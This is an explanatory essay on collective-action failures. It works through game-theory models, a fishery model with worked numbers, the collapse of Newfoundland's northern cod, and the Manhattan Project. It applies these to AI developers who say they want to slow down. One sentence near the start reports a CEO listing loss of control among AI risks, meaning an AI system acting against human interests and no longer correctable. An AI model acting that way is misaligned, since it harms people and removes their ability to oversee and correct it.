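# Why risky technologies get built anyway: collective-action failure in AI, nuclear weapons and overfishing

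## What is a collective-action failure?

A collective-action failure occurs when each member of a group does what is best for itself, and the result is an outcome that every member likes less than one they could have reached together. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why fishing fleets deplete the stocks they depend on, and why states that dreaded nuclear war kept adding to their arsenals. It is also the usual explanation for why people who lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI) continue developing it even though they say it could do harm on a global scale.

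In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview that the technology carries "real dangers" and that "we need to slow down". He said Anthropic would not stop releasing more advanced models but would make sure to test each generation properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In an essay that weekend, he listed loss of control among the risks, meaning that an AI system acts against human interests and people can no longer correct it. Sam Altman, head of rival OpenAI, agreed on the "need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Altman had also told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with other developers, but that some of them might refuse, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The same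 article reports that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition in July for some mechanism to slow the pace. OpenAI said it had paused certain training over safety concerns, but AI development continued.

The collective-action explanation works even if Amodei and Altman mean what they say, which is much of its appeal. It requires only that what is best for one actor differs from what is best for all of them.

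### One hundred actors

A collective-action failure begins with external costs, the part of an action's harm that falls on people other than the one who acts. Suppose there are 100 actors, which could be companies, states or fishing boats. Each can take an action that gains it 10 units but does 1 unit of harm to every one of the 100, itself included. An actor that goes ahead is 9 units better off. The other 99 units of harm are external, so the group as a whole is 90 units worse off.

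Each actor does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. If *k* of the others go ahead, an actor that holds back ends at −*k*. If it goes ahead too, it ends at 10 − (*k* + 1), or 9 − *k*, which is always 9 higher. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. So all 100 actors go ahead, and each gains 10, loses 100 and ends at −90, when each would have stood at 0 if none had acted.

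No actor can repair this alone. If one stops while the other 99 carry on, it falls from minus 90 to minus 99. The bad outcome is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing only its own choice. General restraint is not an equilibrium, because the first actor to break it moves from 0 to 9, while the others lose only 1 each. Explaining the danger to the actors does not help either, because even if they know, publish and regret every number in the example, each still gains 9 by going ahead.

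A partial agreement can benefit all its members, but each would do better still by leaving. Suppose 11 actors hold back and 89 do not. Each of the 11 ends at minus 89, slightly better than the minus 90 they would get with no agreement. If only ten held back, they would just break even. The 89 who gave up nothing rise to minus 79, and a member of the 11 who quietly leaves the agreement rises to minus 80.

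The result also depends on the size of the harm. With five actors instead of 100, and the same gains and costs, each ends at plus 5 if all go ahead. Each act still imposes an external cost of 4 on the others, but all five prefer this outcome to general restraint, so there is no collective-action failure. An actor large enough to bear more than 10 of the harm from its own act would stop without an agreement.

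### Public goods and common pools

Restraint by the 100 actors is a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) defined such a good as one that a group cannot feasibly withhold from any member once one member has it. Many economists add a second condition, taken from Paul Samuelson, that one person's use leaves no less for others. Clean air and national defence meet both conditions. Such goods invite free riding. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing to its cost. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* (2023), the philosopher Tim Juvshik applied the idea to a voluntary pause in AI research. Companies that kept working would get ahead of those that paused, and would later share in whatever safety the pause produced.

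Olson argued that rational people in a large group will not act for their common good, even if they agree completely about what they want, unless someone forces them to or offers each a separate reward for taking part. Many social scientists before him had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it.

Olson's model was a competitive market. All the firms in an industry would like a higher price, but each gains by selling more as long as the price exceeds its cost of producing another unit, so output rises and the price falls. A firm that foresaw this and cut its own output would only lose more, since the price would fall anyway and it would have less to sell. Olson also noted that even though states can call on patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

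The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this argument has become known as the "zero contribution thesis". Stated without exceptions, it is too strong. Many people contribute to common causes, even in large groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some possible reasons: someone has changed their incentives, they have motives besides self-interest, or they have misunderstood their situation. Olson also did not extend the thesis to small groups, where some members may well contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the small members tend to rely on the large ones. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each knows that the project will fail without him, but that a thousand people cannot. The small-group exception matters a good deal for technologies that only a handful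 of companies or states can build.

Whether something is a public good also depends on the group being considered. Olson remarked that military spending that is a public good for one country can be a "public bad" for another.

Fish stocks and clean air are both hard to fence off, but a fish that one boat lands is gone for the rest. A resource that is hard to fence off and is depleted by use is called a common-pool resource. The classic account of the problem is the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a hypothetical pasture open to all. Each herdsman keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage it does to the grass, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon".

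The finance scholar Jonathan Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, accepts Hardin's story of the herdsmen but disagrees about the cause. Hardin was writing mainly against population growth, and blamed the freedom of too many people in a limited world. Karpoff blames open access, which means that anyone may use a resource and nobody can exclude others. Under open access, two boats are enough to cause overfishing, because each must reach the fish before the other does. A single owner of the fishing ground would have good reason to leave some fish for next year. Karpoff quotes a 1919 report on Alaska's fish canneries by two American government biologists, who wrote that whatever one canner spares for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans." Karpoff's remedy is to assign fishing rights and use coercion only to protect them. His account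 of the cause seems better than Hardin's, but the remedy requires a resource that can be divided up and owned.

Among the 100 actors, the temptation to go ahead stays at 9 however many hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that on a common pasture the temptation grows as others hold back, because an extra cow is worth more when the grass is better. An agreement to spare the pasture therefore becomes harder to keep as it succeeds. The group also does best with a moderate number of cows rather than none, so the herdsmen have to settle how much each may use as well as whether to hold back.

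### Four games for two players

Not every standoff has the structure of the 100 actors. Game theorists sort the possibilities with two players, each of whom can hold back or go ahead. Four letters stand for what a player gets:

- T, if it goes ahead while the other holds back (the temptation)
- R, if both hold back (the reward)
- P, if both go ahead (the punishment)
- S, if it holds back while the other goes ahead (the sucker's payoff)

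Only the order of the four matters.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Where the players end up |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both go ahead |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both go ahead |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One goes ahead and the other gives way |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P > S, with R > P | Both hold back, or both go ahead |

The prisoner's dilemma is the 100-actor case with only two actors. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, devised it in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if both kept silent. Confessing corresponds to going ahead, and self-interested players who meet once will both do it. A penalty on going ahead would solve the problem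 if it were large enough to remove the temptation; among the 100 actors, any fine above 9 would be enough. Repetition can also help, since a player who expects to meet the same opponent again has something to lose by going ahead. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, the pair did not go ahead every time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

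In the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay in place. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the rest go hungry. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others will, and leaves only out of fear that someone else will leave. The result can therefore be either general restraint or a general scramble. Good evidence that the others will stay can prevent the scramble, but it may be hard to get in a large group. If success needs ten other hunters and each independently has an even chance of staying, the chance that all ten stay is below one in a thousand.

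In chicken, two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. Each would like the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both, so a driver who is sure that the other will not swerve gives way. The expected outcome is unequal, with a risk of disaster if both drivers misjudge. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, points out that chicken is easier to fix than the prisoner's dilemma. If T (the payoff for staying in the middle while the other swerves) drops below R (the payoff when both swerve), neither driver has any reason to stay in the middle. The same change only turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the players still have to trust each other.

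The remaining case is deadlock, where each player would rather have both go ahead than both hold back. Stanford University's *Other Dilemmas* gives the example of two countries that do not want to disarm and so never reach an arms control agreement. From outside, this looks the same as a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries build weapons and talks fail. But a treaty cannot end a deadlock, because neither side would gain from signing one. Only outside pressure or a change in what the players want would end it. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) passes on a warning from a colleague, Harrison Wagner, that people who study international conflict should consider deadlock before asking why two sides missed a common interest, since they may not have had one.

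### Three tests

A case has to pass three tests before collective action can explain it.

1. Does each actor prefer that all stop rather than that all continue?
2. Does each prefer to continue if the others do?
3. Are they unable to bind one another?

In the notation of two-player games, the first question is whether R is greater than P, and the second is whether P is greater than S. If the actors would rather all continue than all stop, there is no collective-action failure. There may instead be a disagreement, as when a company thinks the danger is small and its critics think it is large, or a conflict of interest, as when a company accepts a risk to the public for profit. Both can be serious, but an agreement among the companies would not help, because they would rather all continue.

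An actor that would stop even if the others continued faces yet another situation. It may be in a game of chicken, or it may bear so much of the harm from its own actions that stopping is in its interest whatever the others do.

People who can bind one another with an enforceable contract should be able to escape a prisoner's dilemma. John Stuart Mill defended laws on working hours on this ground. All workers might prefer a nine-hour day to a ten-hour one, but each gains by working the tenth hour if most others do not, so they need a law to get what they all want. States have no government above them, so, as Oye notes, they cannot guarantee their promises, though they often keep them. Companies in a single country do have a government above them, so whether they can bind one another depends partly on whether that government is willing to act.

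*The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper (Dasdan, 2025), uses a stricter definition with five conditions: there are several independent actors; each chooses between two options, one of which harms others; going ahead is the dominant strategy; the outcome is worse for everyone than joint restraint; and there are serious obstacles to enforcement. Dasdan concludes that AI development meets all five. Requiring a dominant strategy excludes the stag hunt, which the three tests include and in which actors would stop if they were sure the others would too. This matters in practice because those actors need reliable information about each other, whereas actors who would go ahead regardless need a penalty to deter them.

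The answer to the first test depends on what "stop" means. Amodei gave CBS News two reasons for opposing an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. One was that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. This is a collective-action reason, and it would no longer apply if those countries stopped too. The other was that the world would never get the benefits, such as medical cures, which would hold even if every country obeyed the ban. If "stop" means a permanent halt, the case fails the test, because Amodei prefers that all continue. If it means a slower pace, the case appears to pass, since Amodei wants a shared speed limit and doubts only whether rivals will agree to one. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reports that Amodei also told CNN that the wrong people will end up in charge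 of the technology "if we go too slow", which roughly fits a preference for continuing while others do.

Interviews are weak evidence that developers would stop if their rivals did. A developer in a deadlock, with no wish to stop on any terms, loses nothing by claiming that it would stop if they did. Better evidence comes from how a developer responds when a rival offers to hold back, or when a government offers to hold all of them back at once.

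## Why do fishing fleets deplete the stocks they depend on?

Fishing is one of the easier collective-action failures to measure, because governments keep records of boats, landings and prices. The standard explanation of overfishing comes from the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon, who spent the summer of 1951 surveying Prince Edward Island's fishing industry for the federal government. The number of fishermen and traps there had grown a good deal, but lobster landings had not risen in years and the fishermen earned little. Gordon developed a general theory within three years of the survey, according to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, a history of his work.

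Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation came from the fact that the sea yielded no economic rent. Rent is the surplus that the owner of a good field collects after paying all costs. People join a fishery if the average boat's catch would more than cover the cost of a boat. Each new boat leaves fewer fish for the others, an external cost that its owner ignores. Boats keep arriving until the average boat only breaks even and no surplus is left. Costs here include what the crew could have earned elsewhere, so a fisherman who breaks even makes about as much as his next-best job would pay.

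Gordon blamed "common property", but he was describing open access. As the economist Bishop objected, people have successfully managed resources in common since prehistory.

### A fishery in numbers

The model that students now learn also includes an account of how fish multiply, which the American biologist Milner Schaefer added in 1957. Gordon apparently had not read Schaefer's work when he wrote, though textbooks often present him as having built on Schaefer's growth curve. In Gordon's equations an extra boat always raised the total catch, though by less and less, whereas in Schaefer's version the catch peaks and then falls as boats are added.

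*Bioeconomic Models*, a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), sets out the combined model. Without fishing, a stock of weight X grows by rX(1 − X/K) a year, where r is the growth rate when fish are scarce and K is the largest stock the waters can support. Growth is fastest when the stock is at half of K, and slow when there are few fish to breed or the waters are crowded. A fleet of E boats catches qEX a year, where q is the share of the stock that each boat takes. The stock holds steady when catch equals growth, which happens at X = K(1 − qE/r). If fish sell at p per tonne and each boat costs c a year, the fleet's annual profit is pqEX − cE.

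Suppose r = 0.5, K = 1,000 tonnes, q = 0.001, p = 10 and c = 2. With E boats, the steady stock is 1,000 − 2E tonnes, so each extra boat lowers it by 2 tonnes. Under open access, boats enter until one boat's revenue, pqX, equals its cost, c. That happens when the stock falls to X = c/(pq), or 200 tonnes, which takes 400 boats. A sole owner would choose E to maximize the whole fleet's profit, 8E − 0.02E², which peaks at 200 boats.

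| Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (sole owner) | 600 | 120 | 1,200 | 400 | 800 |
| 250 (largest lasting catch) | 500 | 125 | 1,250 | 500 | 750 |
| 300 | 400 | 120 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| 400 (open access) | 200 | 80 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

The owner's fleet is half the size of the open-access fleet and catches 50% more fish. Without an owner, it would grow beyond 200 boats. If one more boat joins, the stock settles at 598 tonnes and the newcomer catches 0.598 tonnes, which sells for 5.98. After paying 2 for the boat, he is 3.98 better off. The other 200 boats lose 0.02 each, or 4 in total, so the fleet as a whole is 0.02 worse off. Someone who owned all 201 boats would therefore remove one, but the newcomer joins because he considers only his own gain.

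Owners keep adding boats for the same reason, and the damage grows. The 400th boat lands 0.2 tonnes but reduces the fleet's total catch by about 0.6 tonnes.

All 400 boats would earn more if they agreed to fish for half the season, at half the cost. Together they would affect the stock only as much as 200 full-season boats, and each would earn 2 instead of nothing. But a boat that went back to a full season while the others kept to the agreement would earn 3.99.

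How far open access depletes a stock depends on the cost of fishing. If a boat cost 6 instead of 2, entry would stop at 200 boats, with no profit left but a plentiful stock of 600 tonnes. In the model in *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2018), when users are few relative to the cost of harvesting, they take no more from an unmanaged commons than they would if they acted together. A fall in harvesting costs can then ruin the same commons.

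The Gordon-Schaefer model is a simplification that assumes constant prices and equipment, and a stock that adjusts immediately to fishing. Real fleets adjust late. In an FAO simulation that starts from an unfished stock, the fleet grows past 630 vessels, although only 578 can break even in the long run, and takes about 50 years to settle. The model also predicts that fishing will stop before the last fish is caught, because scarce fish cost too much to catch, but the species may be unable to recover from that level. According to Choices' *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, Gordon warned that his model did not apply to most fisheries, but few fisheries economists took notice.

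### When a sole owner would deplete the stock too

The sole owner in the table cares about next year's profit as much as this year's, but a real owner can sell fish now and put the money in the bank. The mathematician Colin Clark (1973) showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* that such an owner may do best by fishing a slow-growing stock to extinction.

If an owner has whales worth 100 million that increase by at most 5% a year, harvesting the increase brings in at most 5 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, killing all the whales and banking the proceeds brings in nearly 10 million a year, as long as the whales are cheap to catch. So an owner who cares only about money kills them all. This is true only if the interest rate is well above the stock's growth rate and even the last animals are worth more than they cost to catch. Clark's best-known example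 was blue whales, which breed slowly.

In the fishery above, an owner facing 10% interest would keep 537 tonnes of fish instead of 600. If the stock grew a tenth as fast (r = 0.05), he would keep only 290. He would never go below 200, because below that a fish costs more to catch than it sells for. The University of Oslo lecture notes *Resource Economics* (2012) point out that open access has the same effect as an infinite interest rate, because a boat has no claim on the fish it leaves for next year.

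The initial size of the stock can also matter. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser found in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that when profit is not proportional to the catch, extinction pays only if the stock is already small. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper added that if a species cannot survive below some minimum population, driving a small enough stock to extinction can pay at any interest rate.

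A depleted stock is therefore not proof of a commons problem. One also has to ask what an owner without rivals would have done.

### Subsidies, better gear and the rush for a quota

Under open access the stock settles at c/(pq), so anything that makes fishing cheaper or more productive leaves fewer fish. Suppose a government pays half the cost of each boat, so c falls from 2 to 1. The fleet grows to 450 boats, the stock drops to 100 tonnes and the catch drops to 45. The fish sell for 450 but cost 900 to catch. Taxpayers cover the difference, and the boats still only break even.

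Better gear has a similar effect. If sonar and stronger engines double the share of the stock that each boat can take, open access again ends with 100 tonnes of fish and a catch of 45, but with 225 boats. The same equipment would raise a sole owner's profit from 800 to about 1,010. Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, make the general point that when property rights are perfect, technological progress can only raise what people are able to consume, but it can easily lower it when they are not. A higher price for fish also draws in more boats, although Copeland and Taylor find that in some countries it makes the resource valuable enough to protect.

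A government could respond by limiting the total catch. Suppose it enforces a limit of 120 tonnes, which keeps the stock at 600, but lets anyone fish until the fleet reaches the limit. If a boat costs 2 whether it works for twelve months or four, boats will join until 600 of them share revenue of 1,200. They will catch the whole quota in a third of the year and make no profit, and the fleet will be larger than under open access. The Oslo notes call this the "race to fish" and say it may in some cases be worse than no regulation. The 600 owners can barely cover their costs, so they would all like a larger quota.

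Limits on equipment have their own weakness. Fishermen who may not add boats can buy bigger ones, as Copeland and Taylor note.

### Newfoundland cod before 1977

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where European boats began catching them around 1500. In the century before 1950, boats took about 250,000 tonnes a year without any obvious sign of decline, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament. Anyone could fish the offshore banks in those years, so open access did not deplete the stock by itself. Boats were slow and catching fish was hard work, much as in the example with costly boats.

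Factory trawlers changed this in the 1950s and 1960s. They could stay at sea for months, find shoals with sonar and freeze the catch on board. About 200 of them were working off Newfoundland by the late 1960s, according to Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000). Canada could not keep them out, because its waters extended only 3 nautical miles from the coast until 1970, and 12 after that. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, and foreign fleets took about 80% of it, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. The total weight of fish large enough to catch fell by 82% between 1962 and 1977.

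An international commission introduced catch limits for the stock in 1973, but set them too high to restrain anyone. The limit for 1974 was 657,000 tonnes, and the boats landed about 372,000.

This fits Gordon's account closely, because the banks were under open access and each boat was taking a larger share of the fish. There is also some evidence of what a single owner would have done. On 1 January 1977 Canada claimed control of the waters out to 200 miles. By 1978 the catch limit was 135,000 tonnes, less than half the 1976 limit, and the stock began to grow again.

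### Newfoundland cod under one government

Open access mostly ended in 1977. On average, only 3% to 5% of the stock was outside the 200-mile line at any time, and by 1988 Canadian boats were taking about 90% of the catch. Yet the stock collapsed 15 years after Canada took charge. Emery's figures show that catch limits came down slowly.

| Year | Reported catch (thousand tonnes) | Catch limit (thousand tonnes) |
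|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 138 | 135 |
| 1984 | 232 | 266 |
| 1988 | 269 | 266 |
| 1989 | 253 | 235 |
| 1990 | 219 | 199 |
| 1991 | 150 | 190 |

Canadian boats as a group never caught more than the total limit, but the limit was too high, at first mainly because of bad estimates. Government scientists judged the size of the stock largely from how much commercial trawlers caught. In the model, a boat's catch is qX, so if better gear doubles q while the stock halves, each trawler catches as much as before. The scientists also left out the undersized fish that crews threw overboard, and they ignored reports from inshore fishermen that cod were becoming smaller and scarcer. The inshore catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986.

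In 1982 a federal task force expected Canada's quota to reach 400,000 tonnes within five years. An internal review in 1989 found that the fisheries department had overestimated the stock by as much as 100%. The policy was to take about 16% of the fishable stock each year. If the stock was half the estimated size, a catch meant to take 16% would have taken about 32%.

Politics mattered more once the mistake was known. In January 1989 federal scientists said that keeping to the policy meant cutting the limit to 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000, a level meant to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". In 1990 a review panel called for an urgent reduction in fishing. The minister accepted its main recommendations but rejected a further cut to that year's limit. Even in 1991, a poor year, the fishery supported some 31,000 jobs, directly or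 indirectly, and many coastal towns had little other work.

Public money also helped keep people fishing. The 1982 task force counted government income payments as part of a reasonable income for fishery workers. These payments reduce the amount a crew needs to earn from fish, so they work like a subsidy for boats.

Chisholm argues in *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse* that people were wrong to blame the scientists, because weak science mainly made it easier for the government to pursue economic and political aims that led to overfishing. This is convincing from 1989 onwards, when ministers had the lower figure and did not adopt it, but less so for earlier years, when the official estimates supported the high limits.

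Canada did not control fishing outside its 200-mile line. The European Community rejected the international quotas there from 1986, and over the next six years its boats caught five times the cod, flounder and redfish those quotas allowed. It argued that banning cod fishing outside the line made no sense while Canada was fishing the same stock inside it. Canadian surveillance estimates show that foreign boats caught 48,900 tonnes of cod outside the line in 1991, when Canadian boats took about 120,000. Foreign boats therefore made the final years worse, but Canada controlled most of the fishing.

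The water was also extremely cold in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing peaked around 1992 to 1994, at a rate that would kill about nine in ten of the older cod in a year. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman studied 20 cod stocks in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* and attributed the declines more to fishing. They found that deaths from fishing were very high in the years before the stocks collapsed, and that poor survival of young fish did not explain the stocks' low points.

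The timing suggests that fishing and natural deaths both reduced the northern cod stock. The weight of spawning fish fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to about 400,000 in 1988, before the worst of the natural deaths. By 1992 it was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes. That July, Canada banned commercial fishing for northern cod, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

### Since the ban

The government announced the ban for two years, but it lasted 32, though small inshore fisheries continued in most of those years. In the worked example, a stock cut to 50 tonnes and then left alone would recover to 500 in about six years. Northern cod kept declining until 1995 and recovered only slowly after that, even though fishing has killed less than 5% of the older fish a year since 2004. The example's simple growth curve leaves out the possibility that the food supply collapses along with the stock.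 Capelin, which cod eat, have never returned to their old numbers, and federal scientists attribute most of the natural deaths among cod since 2010 to the capelin shortage.

Canada lifted the ban in 2024. The stock had grown, but scientists had also revised their methods and lowered the threshold below which they consider it critical. Scientists estimate that the spawning stock was 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a likely range of 423,000 to 696,000. That is about a third of the old estimate for 1962, although the two figures come from different methods. Fisheries and Oceans Canada cautions that the stock's official status has tended to improve more than its total weight justifies, because the thresholds keep coming down.

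Canada's commercial quota for Northern cod rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had asked the government to hold the total catch from all sources at its 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes. It cited uncertain stock estimates and recreational fishing, which may take thousands of tonnes a year that nobody fully counts. Federal scientists estimated a 36% chance that the stock would be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if the catch stayed at the 2025 level, and a 44% chance if it rose to one and a half times that level, which is close to what the new quota allows.

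## Why did states build nuclear weapons after seeing the danger?

The boat owners in the last section each wanted more fish, but two states can end up in an arms race even if each wants only to be left alone by the other. What one state does to make itself safer makes the other less safe, so both arm. This is called the security dilemma, and the standard account of it is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis.

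Most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence, unlike bars on a window, which alarm only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain. Jervis thinks Grey was partly right, because Germany had built its navy against Britain, but that the British often forgot their own navy already threatened Germany.

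### How fear alone can start a race

Jervis begins with the stag hunt. Each state's first choice is for both to be disarmed, its second is to be the only one armed, its third is for both to be armed, and its last is to be disarmed while the other is armed. Suppose these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a state thinks the other will stay disarmed with probability *p*. The expected value of staying disarmed is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and the expected value of arming is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so staying disarmed is better if *p* is above one half.

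But being the only unarmed state could mean conquest. If that outcome is worth −10 instead of 1, holding back is better only if *p* is above 12/13, or about 92%. A government that is 90% sure its neighbour will hold back will therefore arm. An equally peaceful neighbour will arm too if it can guess at this reasoning, because it then has reason to doubt the government's restraint. Each then gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

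A rival's good intentions today don't guarantee safety later, because no government can bind its successors. Leaders also tend to assume that others can see they are harmless. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. A leader who reasons this way takes a rival's fear as proof of bad intentions.

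Planners can also overlook the possibility that both sides will hold back. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. It concluded that Britain should build.

Inspection can ease the dilemma, and so can anything that makes being cheated less disastrous. A state that could survive a rival's head start can wait to see what the rival does.

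### The fear of a German bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion. He thought scientists had no business making such a weapon and tried to forget the idea, but he worried that physicists in Germany would have fewer scruples. After Germany invaded Poland, he began experiments in Liverpool. He recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he wanted to have a bomb so that nobody would use one, since Hitler would know the other side could retaliate.

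Rotblat's reasoning meets all three tests for a collective-action failure. He would have liked neither side to have the bomb, he preferred to build one if Germany was building one, and two countries at war could not hold each other to a promise not to build one.

In early 1944 Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, at its Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. He soon saw how much work the bomb took, even for a country with its industry intact, and concluded that Germany would probably lose the war before it could build one. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. Like the state that is 90% sure of its neighbour, he acted on a small chance because the possible loss was so large.

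In late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. Rotblat learned that the Germans, whom the Americans had been racing to beat, had given up long before. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The project tested its first bomb, Trinity, less than seven months later.

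### Why the others stayed

In *Rotblat Account*, written about 40 years later, Rotblat listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These colleagues felt that any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience. Most scientists, he wrote, were content to let others decide how to use their work.

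Of these reasons, only the fear for careers resembles a collective-action failure. Several scientists may have wanted the project to end, but each would have suffered for leaving, and one departure would not have stopped it. When Rotblat asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the accusation was false, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, who was still in Poland, so colleagues who might have followed his example never learned his real reason.

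Rotblat's account depends on his memory of old conversations. His biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated" than he made them sound, though "no less noble". Other evidence supports his impression that few colleagues objected. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, describes him as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. *In Any Light*, a history by Galison and Bernstein (1989), found that virtually no scientist challenged developing the bomb before Germany's defeat, and that few opposed using it on Japan.

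The people in charge had further reasons to continue. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union, and in 1944 they urged the government to consider international control of atomic energy. But President Roosevelt and his secretary of war chose to keep the work secret. In May 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told a meeting of senior advisers that the country should push ahead with nuclear weapons to stay in the lead, while trying to improve relations with Russia. Most of those present agreed, though in a security dilemma it is hard to reassure a rival while trying to outpace it.

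The research also led to bigger weapons. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, recommended work on bombs a thousand times more powerful than the one they were about to test.

The collective-action explanation fits the start of the project much better than its completion. By 1945 the United States expected the bomb to give it an advantage against Japan and in later dealings with the Soviet Union. There is little sign that its leaders would have given up that advantage in return for a promise from anyone else, so the explanation probably fails the first test here.

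### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists had also considered a more immediate danger. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that the heat of an atomic bomb could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Atomic bombs work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, but only at extreme temperatures, which a fission bomb would produce. Oppenheimer took the problem, which concerned both the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, to Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, according to Compton's later account in Nautilus.

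A fusion fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss comes from electrons, which take up energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues set out this calculation in a 1946 report. They chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as a very high rate of fusion, and the losses still always exceeded the gains. The margin was narrower at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much bigger than those then planned could have reached those temperatures.

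*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes this as a fairly definitive refutation, but notes that the report called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

How much risk the project's leaders were willing to accept is less clear. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck, in an interview published in 1959, that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent cannot see where this figure came from, because Konopinski's report does not estimate a probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected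 the story, and Kent infers that Compton did consider a risk of about that size the most that was acceptable.

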